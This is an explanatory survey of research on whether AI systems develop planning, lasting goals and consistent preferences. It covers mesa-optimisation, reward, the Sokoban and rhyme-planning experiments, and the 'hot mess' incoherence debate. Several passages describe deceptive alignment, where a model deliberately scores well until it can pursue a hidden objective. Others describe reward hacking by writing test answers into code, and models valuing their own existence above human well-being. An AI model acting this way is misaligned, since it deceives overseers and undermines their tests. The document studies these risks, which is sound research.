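Even a safe predictor may lose to agents in the market. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued this in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool that waits for a person to approve each step is slower than a system that acts by itself, so a trading firm that insists on approval will lose money to one that doesn't. Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own experiments, training examples and calculations learns more than one that accepts whatever people give it.

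Bengio has a partial answer to the second argument. A Scientist AI could propose experiments by calculating which would best separate its theories. Running an experiment teaches nothing if two equally likely theories predict the same result, but one run can decide between them if they predict opposite results. People could then run the proposed experiments and add the results to the next round of training data. The system would gain some of the benefit of choosing what to learn, though at the speed of a human laboratory. The calculation is itself a search for something useful, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the system would have to be kept from finding ways to tamper with the source of its information.

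Experience since 2016 mostly supports Branwen's view. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, the best score on a test of real software engineering problems rose from 2% at the start of 2024 to 71.7% that December. TIME links such gains to training that rewards models for series of actions that solve a problem. Other things also improved that year, so the rise can't all be attributed to this training. But Bengio's design rules out such rewards for the predictor, and nobody has shown that it could perform as well without them.

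Bengio accepts much of the economic argument. He and his colleagues wrote in 2025 that competition between companies and countries selects for more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can prevent this. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer technology can provide most of the benefits. In January 2026, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* reported that he was increasingly confident in a technical solution, but acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still pursuing agents under pressure for quick profits. A later CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, described him as wanting companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable systems, which suggests he does not expect predictors to win customers by themselves.

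The safety filter is easier to sell, because a company can use one without giving up its agents. The filter could make those agents safer, but it could also persuade more cautious customers to buy them. The main commercial use of a system without agency would then be to increase the use of agents.

LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. Bengio said he planned to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI companies would pay to train a system as large as the leading models. The 2026 paper gives a mathematical argument but leaves open whether current training methods can produce a Scientist AI that predicts as well as a language model. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the system at scale. The evaluations should give a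 first idea of how much less capable a system is when developers train it to predict and never reward it for the effects of its predictions.

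## Whether training can produce planning inside a network

Bengio and colleagues' bound on dangerous predictors is useful only if training for accuracy doesn't also tend to produce planners. The loss can't show whether training does this, because it measures only the network's outputs, and any planning happens between input and output.

Planning within a task is also different from having a lasting objective. A taxi driver's plan for reaching the station ends when the passenger gets out. If she takes every airport job she can because she is saving for her own cab, that objective lasts across jobs. A network that planned within a task would refute the claim that fitted systems can only react. But it wouldn't show that any network has a lasting objective, which could give a system its own reason to mislead people from one task to the next.

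### Why training might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the base objective, which is the loss or reward that training optimises, from the internal objective that guides a learned optimiser's search. Programmers write the base objective, but the internal objective is whatever gradient descent happened to find that gave good results in training.

Gradient descent need not produce a search procedure if a few rules are enough to play well, as they are in noughts and crosses. Chess has too many positions for a few rules to cover. In 2019 the best chess and Go programs relied on a search procedure that programmers had added by hand. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without this added search would plausibly have to learn something similar.

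A toy model illustrates when search is useful. It measures optimisation in bits, with one bit for each halving of the remaining options. Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits in total, and it takes 400 of them to build a search that contributes 20 bits whenever the network runs. Training divides the other 600 bits equally among rules for particular situations.

| Number of different situations | Bits per situation, rules only | Bits per situation, rules and search |
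|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 + 20 = 80 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 + 20 = 26 |

Search works better than rules unless there are few situations, because it can use all its computation on the current one. Search may also be simpler, since a list of every turn in a long maze takes more information than a general method for solving mazes. Training that favours simple networks might therefore find the method even when there is only one maze to train on.

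Hubinger and colleagues admit that the toy model makes questionable assumptions, most importantly that every situation needs a completely different response. Driving in rain and driving in the dark have a lot in common, so one good habit can serve for both. Gradient descent also works in small steps, and half a search algorithm may be no better than none, so training might never reach a whole one. Limits on computation favour stored rules too. This last obstacle has shrunk since 2019, because reasoning models write out intermediate text and can use it later. Hubinger and colleagues expected the ability to store and recall results to make learned optimisers more likely.

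### What a good score hides

Suppose engineers reward an agent for reaching the door in a series of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things will get the same score. They will behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. Because their scores are the same, training by gradient descent can't favour one over the other, and a thousand more mazes with red doors wouldn't help. The agent that collected keys and ignored the chests had learned the wrong target in much the same way.

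Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, which they call deceptive alignment. A learned optimiser might understand its training well enough to score highly on purpose, as a means to some other objective. It would look perfectly trained until it had an opportunity to pursue that objective. The objective would have to extend beyond a single task, since otherwise the network would gain nothing by waiting. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues were certain that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous learned optimisers, and their case for expecting them later was theoretical.

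### Whether reward becomes the aim

Christiano guessed that the internal objective would be reward, or something correlated with reward in training. Alexander Turner argued against the first possibility in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*.

Turner uses "reward optimiser" for an agent that would choose reward over completing its task. If engineers reward such an agent for eating pizza, it would rather have the reward and no pizza than the pizza and no reward. Turner doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce agents of this kind, because on this account reward shapes an agent's behaviour without becoming its goal. In the earlier example with actions A and B, the training software made the network more likely to choose B because B scored 1. The network never received that score as an input, and nothing in the procedure required it to represent the score.

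In 2023 Turner added a note that limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO, which developers have often used on language models. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that Gwern Branwen disagreed with Turner and thought reward was the target for a broad range of algorithms. Some cases clearly support Branwen. LeCun's planner, for example, searches for actions with a low predicted cost, so the designers' score is an explicit objective while it runs.

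People often cite cheating as evidence against Turner. A model asked to produce working code may instead write the answers to the tests into its program. Turner replies that the model has found a solution nobody intended, which isn't the same as seeking a reward for its own sake. This seems right, though the two behaviours would look identical in most tests.

Turner's argument shows that reward need not become a system's aim, but it still could. A language model's training data includes a great deal about how engineers train language models, so the model could represent reward without ever receiving it as an input. The argument is also not very comforting, because if writing down a reward doesn't give a system that goal, developers can't choose the system's goal just by writing a better reward.

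### A search for better predictions

A related objection is that a network trained only to predict should develop only searches for better predictions, if training selects only for low loss. For example, the network might try out several explanations of a text without having any goal outside it.

Early work on how language models learn from examples in their prompts fits this picture. Von Oswald and colleagues showed how one layer of a simplified transformer, the kind of network used in language models, could carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. Small transformers that they trained on simple regression problems learned to behave in much the same way. Given some pairs of numbers, such a network in effect fits a line to them while it runs, without changing its parameters. It is arguably a learned optimiser, but its internal objective is to reduce the error on the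 examples in its prompt, and none of this persists after the prompt is gone. Results from small networks doing regression are also weak evidence about chatbots.

The objection is weaker when the text comes from people. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people often act as optimisers, so a system that predicts them well probably needs some machinery for reasoning about optimisation, which it could reuse. For example, a model predicts a chess champion's moves better if it can find good moves itself. Searching for those moves is planning, but the goal comes from the character in the text. The model searches for checkmate because the champion wants it, and would search for something else if the next document were about a burglar.

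The objection is therefore strongest for a pure predictor like the one Bengio proposes, and is much weaker for commercial models, which developers also train with reinforcement learning.

### Routes in a box-pushing puzzle

The clearest experiments on whether real networks plan use games. In 2024 Jenner and colleagues reported evidence that a chess-playing network looks ahead to later moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a network could form a plan, judge it and act on it.

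The network played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Each board was eight squares by eight and had four boxes. The network learned by reinforcement learning and had no built-in simulator or search, but it performed three rounds of computation before every move and kept a memory between moves.

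The researchers first trained probes, which are simple classifiers used to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step there again and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. Both did far better with the network's internal numbers than with the board alone.

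The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels, a short route appeared first, then a longer one that worked replaced it. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the routes became more accurate over successive rounds of computation.

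A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so the researchers also tried to change the plan. They prepared 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which a box could. The network normally takes the short path. They altered its internal numbers to mark the short path as unused and to mark the first step of the long one. They counted an alteration as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long path. For comparison, they made alterations of similar size using random probes.

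| Where they altered the network | Player takes the long path | With random probes | Box takes the long path | With random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second layer | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third layer | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random probes varied widely, so the exact size of some of these gaps is uncertain. But the arrows are clearly related to where the network goes, and they became readable at about the same point in training as the network began to benefit from extra computing time.

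Other work on Sokoban supports this. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan inside a network that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead and influenced them. Training had encouraged the network to move the player in circles at the start of some levels, which gave it more rounds of computation before it had to commit to a course of action. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traced part of the mechanism to sets of internal numbers that represent a tendency to move in a certain direction, either soon or later. It also reports that the proportion of levels solved rises by 4.7% if the network sees the first position ten times before it moves.

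So a process that only raises a reward can produce planning that nobody programmed. It is less certain that these networks are learned optimisers in Hubinger and colleagues' strict sense, which requires an explicit objective inside the network. Bush and colleagues found plans and signs of evaluation, but no separate score. Sokoban may also be an unusually favourable case, because the network's internal numbers are laid out in a grid like the board. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in another game and another type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

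All of this is planning within a task. The level ends once the boxes are on their targets, and we can't learn from a network that only plays Sokoban whether an objective would carry over to other work.

### What a competent agent has to know

The Sokoban network predicts the results of its moves, although nobody gave it a model of the game. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and an action.

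They recover this model from the agent's choices, without examining its internals. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 30% of the time. An experimenter gives the robot ten pushes and lets it choose between two goals: the door opens at most twice, or it opens at least three times. A competent robot chooses "at least three", which has a 62% chance. When the options are "at most three" and "at least four", it chooses "at most three", which has a 65% chance. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the robot's policy reflects a probability of roughly 30%. Giving the robot more pushes makes the estimate more precise.

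The theorem limits how wrong the recovered probability can be. Let *p* be the true probability and *n* the largest number of sub-goals, one after another, that the agent can handle. The agent's failure rate *δ* means that its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. The error is then at most

√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the agent is half as likely to succeed as a perfect one, so *δ* is 0.5. The error is then at most 0.14 with 51 sub-goals and at most 0.014 with 5,001. Even a rather poor agent must therefore know its environment well if it can handle very long sequences of sub-goals. But an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step without having a world model.

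The bound is much weaker for rare events. If *p* is one in a thousand, the agent with 51 sub-goals could be wrong by 0.009, which is nine times the true probability. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to recover a model from a capable agent and use it to check for accidents, since serious accidents are usually rare.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, that the agent can observe it completely, and that the agent doesn't act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's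 assumptions, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

However, a world model is knowledge rather than a goal. In the theorem, the experimenter supplies every goal, and the agent has to be good at whichever it gets. Richens and colleagues stress that they proved the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. The knowledge could be spread across many habits. The theorem resembles Soares's argument about long tasks, but it shows only that a competent agent has knowledge, not that it wants anything.

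Learning an accurate world model seems to bring a system closer to pursuing a goal, because anyone with such a model can work out good actions for any well-defined objective without collecting more data. If a language model has learned one, a sentence in the prompt may be enough to supply the objective.

### Planned rhymes

Language models are harder to study than Sokoban players, and most of the evidence comes from poems. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the line often ended in "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed too. When they inserted a feature for either "rabbit"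 or "green" in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues point out that this evidence came from a few examples in one private model, so outsiders can't repeat it. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For pairs of rhymes such as "-ick" and "-ain", they measured the average difference between a model's internal numbers at the ends of lines with one rhyme and at the ends of lines with the other. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the model's internal numbers at a single token and let it write the next line. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one.

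To find out whether the model had written the rest of the line to lead up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. It chose a word with the planned rhyme more often than chance would predict. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and occurs even in models with a billion parameters.

Two other groups are more cautious. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it both to produce a particular later word and to prepare for that word. One of their tests uses the phrase "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", the model must already represent "accountant". Of the five sizes of Qwen-3 they examined in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably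 chose "an" when it was correct, while the smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many mistakes.

The researchers' results for couplets were weaker. When they altered the rhyme features, the larger models switched to a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the lines written under this alteration led to the new rhyme no more easily than the original lines did. The models represented the rhyme sound in advance but did little to adjust the earlier words to suit it.

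Ma and Rui (2026) studied 14 models in *Where's the Plan?*. In the largest model in each family, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced a model's internal numbers at one position with those from a line with a different rhyme, and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme.

| Model | Switches after a change at the last word of the first line | Switches after a change at the line break |
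|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the parts of a network that copy information from one token to another. The other models apparently retrieved the information from the last word of the first line whenever they needed it.

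Some of Maar and colleagues' results are ambiguous because they could reflect memory rather than planning. If researchers change a model's internal record of "fright" so that it resembles "fear", the model will rhyme with "fear" even if it doesn't start working out the rhyme until the end of the line. The test with the missing word is better evidence of planning, because it shows that the words before the rhyme made it easier to guess. Hanna and Ameisen's negative result doesn't directly contradict this. They kept the altered rhyme features in place during their test, so the model already had the rhyme from another source and needed less information from the line. The two groups that tested Gemma-3-27B agree that it uses the line break. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the Llama model is more than twice as large.

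Even the best of these plans covers only a line of poetry. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-token training puts little pressure on models to plan further ahead. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant" next. A model that trains on its own outputs has to continue from its own mistakes, so they expect reinforcement learning to create more pressure to plan. If they are right, we may learn rather little from poems about the agents that companies now sell.

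None of these experiments looked for an objective that lasts across tasks. Such an objective would be much harder to find than a planned rhyme or Sokoban route, where researchers know in advance which word or square to look for. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting instead from a general action, such as refusing a request or making a certain suggestion, and tracing its causes back through the network. Few researchers have tried this. Anything they found would count as a lasting objective only if it also helped cause actions in tasks that had little else in common.

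## Whether more capable models pursue goals more consistently

A lasting objective should also be detectable from a system's behaviour, because the system should push towards the same outcome every time it runs, even if that outcome is the wrong one. On the capability-gain view, this consistency should increase with capability, because a system that drifts from its goal can't finish long, hard tasks. Critics expect a capable but erratic tool that usually does the job but fails in different ways when it goes wrong.

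### Two kinds of error

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) made this disagreement measurable. They did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic in summer 2025. The title comes from a 2023 essay by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who suggested that more intelligent things tend to be more of a "hot mess", meaning that no single goal describes their behaviour well.

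A bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too much has a bias. One that shows a different weight each time someone steps on it has variance. Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same question many times and divided its error in the same way:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is the error of the model's average answer, and the variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average, so that all the error comes from scatter.

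Suppose a model has an error of 0.20, with 0.05 from squared bias and 0.15 from variance. Its error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. A better model has an error of 0.08, with 0.01 from squared bias and 0.07 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.07 / 0.08 = 0.875. Variance is less than half what it was, but squared bias has fallen by 80%, so the remaining failures are less consistent.

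For programming tasks, the researchers scored each unit test (an automatic check on one piece of a program) as 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed. With a single test, the arithmetic works out like this:

| Share of runs that pass | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

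On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from 50% to 90% will seem to fail more erratically. Over many tests, error-incoherence need not rise with the pass rate. A model that always passes nine tests and always fails a tenth has a 90% pass rate but an error-incoherence of 0. A high error-incoherence therefore means that most of a model's failures are on tests it sometimes passes.

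### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept changes to its objectives. The researchers normally collected at least 30 answers to each question. In the main multiple-choice tests, the leading models could give a probability for each option, so they could express doubt instead of guessing.

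The clearest result was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared answers to the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The answers with more reasoning had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The similar accuracy matters because a higher pass rate alone could have raised error-incoherence.

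Model size had a mixed effect on consistency. The researchers grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions.

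They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a hand-written program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they got better at locating the lowest point sooner than they got better at moving towards it consistently.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more. With o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. In the first example above, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.15 to about 0.04 and the error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.43. Averaging is of little use to an agent that makes payments, because the money is gone after the first attempt.

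Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. They worry relatively more about goals that developers train for by mistake. A model that becomes very good at earning a badly chosen reward would fail consistently. Their tests avoided this problem because the intended target was clear enough.

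### Whether erratic failure is safer

The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, objected that this definition has little to do with the ordinary meaning of incoherence. Under the definition, a broken program that always gives the same answer counts as extremely coherent, while a powerful model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost completely incoherent. RobertM saw no reason to infer that such a model wouldn't pursue goals against people's interests.

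One of the researchers answered that this model would still be much less worrying than one with the numbers reversed, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would differ between copies and change over time. This is a fair point about coordinated action. If a bank runs a thousand copies of an agent, a shared fault could lead all of them to the same account. Unrelated faults wouldn't combine in this way, though they could still cost the bank a great deal of money.

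Error-incoherence describes only a model's failures, and a model that does everything its testers ask has no error to divide into bias and variance. RobertM objected that the study more or less assumes away deceptive models. The researcher replied that deception would count as bias, because a deceptive model consistently brings about an outcome its developers don't want. That is true once the model brings about that outcome, but as RobertM pointed out, its bias and variance will both be low while it is behaving well in tests.

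Bias also doesn't distinguish ignorance from bad aims. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a misconception rather than a bad aim. RobertM made this criticism of the imitation optimisers, since the small networks missed the bottom of the bowl because they couldn't find it. Variance is ambiguous too. One commenter observed that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player could look incoherent.

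A survey that Hägele and colleagues included with their experiments gives a further reason for caution. One group ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply to the essay that first reported the survey, argues that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusions drawn from it. Even if the rankings are right, they aren't very reassuring. A commenter on RobertM's post thought that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, yet it is far more powerful.

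RobertM also thought the researchers had presented the results on model size selectively. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. One of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and accepted that parts of the text had overstated the implications for superintelligence. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

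The result on long reasoning has held up better, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions themselves could produce it. A short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can end up at any of them. Longer answers would then vary more, whoever gave them. The bank would still see that variation in its agents' work, but the variation would be weaker evidence about how these models are built.

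*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes separating errors by cause. An agent may lose track of an instruction it received thousands of tokens earlier, fail to look up a fact that would have stopped it, or have all the facts and weigh them badly. The essay predicts that lost instructions explain most of the inconsistency, and suggests repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the error goes away. Nobody has reported the result of this test. If the prediction is right, much of the inconsistency is a memory problem, and developers might remove it without changing what the models aim at.

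### Doing less than one can

A model may perform poorly because it lacks ability or because it fails to use the ability it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it would achieve if it fully used the abilities it has shown elsewhere.

Suppose stacking two blocks at random gives a tower 15 cm high on average. A model would reach 17 cm if it used its abilities fully, but it reaches only 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model with few abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

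The researchers worked out the middle number by testing the parts of a task separately. In the tower task, a model had to find the two tallest blocks with a noisy measuring tool, which it could use any number of times. They first asked it only to estimate the height of one block, recorded its errors, and then simulated how tall a tower it could build with estimates that accurate. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and building them while some actions went wrong and passages from Wikipedia interrupted the work. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

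Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. They all took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and went ahead without doing so. Its towers were worse as a result. GPT-4o could build specified towers almost perfectly, but it did no better than other models when it also had to decide what to build.

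Greater ability does not always bring greater goal-directedness, as critics of the capability-gain view would expect. But the models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of the newest models in the test, came closest to full scores. This fits the capability-gain view, but eight models are too few to establish a trend.

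Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with the encouragement, it performed well below its ability.

A low score doesn't prove that a model has no aims. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far a model pursued the goal in the prompt, and they mention that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity effectively. The study also left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions. Companies now build many of their agents on reasoning models, so these scores may be of little use for judging current products.

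### Keys without doors

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a single model more closely: GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid with walls and had to walk to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from no obstacles to a full maze.

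The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the map. This is some evidence against the idea that any small change in a description can disrupt a language model's performance, although these changes affected the layout and not the wording.

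The model also handled a subgoal well. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. On a different map with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs on that map, compared with 76% on the same map without a key.

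This resembles the key-hoarding agent that Thorstad thought too simple to reveal much about advanced systems. GPT-OSS-20B had an explanation of the key and the door in its prompt but still took a detour toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The tendency was weak, since the model usually reached the goal anyway, but it came from training rather than from the user.

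They then examined the model's internal numbers with a probe, as Bush and colleagues did for Sokoban. The probe recovered a rough map of the grid, with about 70% of the squares identified correctly and the model and the goal placed close to their real positions. They worked out the best move on this map and compared it with the model's actual move.

On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered one, so many mistakes may come from an inaccurate map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. A visitor with a poor map of a city might take several different wrong turns while heading for the same station. Hägele and colleagues' measure would count these varied wrong turns as incoherence, even though the visitor's goal never changed.

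The 58% is less impressive than it sounds because two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so even a random mistake would sometimes fit the recovered map. It is also unclear how much the model relies on the information the probe reads. Changing the internal numbers in a single layer did not alter the model's moves, and the researchers had to change every layer at once to have an effect. These results come from one fairly small model on a simple task.

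### Preferences that fit together

A system with aims of its own should also have preferences that are consistent with one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*, using 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed the models pairs of outcomes, asked which they would prefer, and repeated the questions with the order of each pair reversed.

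One test of consistency is whether a model's preferences form cycles, as when it prefers a parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to a holiday and the holiday to the parrot. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. The share fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% in the largest models.

Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it, with some random variation to allow for inconsistent answers. If one outcome's average utility is one unit higher than another's and each has a variance of 1, the model should choose the first about 76% of the time. These utilities fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. They concluded that value systems emerge as models grow, and that some of these values are disturbing. In some cases, models valued their own existence above human well-being.

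This is the strongest evidence that more capable models pursue goals more consistently, but Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that it proves less than it seems to. It is fairly easy to fit numbers to a fixed list of choices, so they checked whether the same values extend to new cases. For example, someone who prefers a week by the sea to a new bicycle should also prefer a week by the sea with better weather to the bicycle.

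They made seven versions of each of 100 of the outcomes, ordered from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if its preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. The table shows how often three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
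| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the middle one did best both with and without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply emerge with capability. They suggest that the methods companies use to make small models from large ones might make the small ones more coherent.

The test is strict. With 20 trials, a single answer can lower the rate from 50% to 45% at one step, which fails the whole comparison. But a flat line passes, so a model that always rejects the outcome in favour of the other statement passes too. This makes the exact percentages hard to interpret. However, all three models took the same test, and its strictness alone seems unlikely to explain why the largest model scored lower than the middle one.

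Reasoning made these stated preferences more consistent, whereas Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with less consistent errors. The two results are compatible, because reasoning models may be more consistent than models that answer at once and still make their least consistent errors when they reason longest. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger reasoning budgets improved consistency slightly, which fits this explanation.

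Both studies of preferences also rely on models' answers to forced choices between two options, and a model gives up nothing by answering. The evidence would be more convincing if an agent gave up part of an assigned task to bring about an outcome it had chosen in such a question, and did so in several tasks with little else in common.

### Tests from later in 2026

More recently, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested whether agents behave the same way when they repeat a task. The study ran six models through 19 tasks involving tools such as databases and calendars, for a total of 1,140 runs. The agents were more consistent in choosing the same tools in the same order than in giving those tools the same inputs, scoring 0.87 and 0.69 respectively on a scale where 1 means identical behaviour. The bank's agent, for example, might always open the payment system after checking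 the invoice but sometimes enter a different amount.

*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading systems behaved about as consistently on hard tasks as on easy ones. Meta's open Llama models varied more. The largest was more consistent on hard tasks, while a smaller one was less consistent. Behavioural consistency is a different measure from error-incoherence, since an agent can take the same route every time and still fail. The paper also defines hard tasks as those that no agent solved in any run. Still, the results for the leading systems are evidence against the claim that erratic behaviour grows with difficulty in all models.

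Consistency between runs is not always a sign of skill. Molinaro, August and Perszyk (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let models choose which goals to practise, as people do when they teach themselves a game. Human players explored gradually and differed widely from each other. Most models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either found one solution and kept using it or did surprisingly badly. Copies of the same model behaved much alike. Many copies of one agent may therefore share more habits than the same number of people would, which makes their faults less likely to be unrelated.

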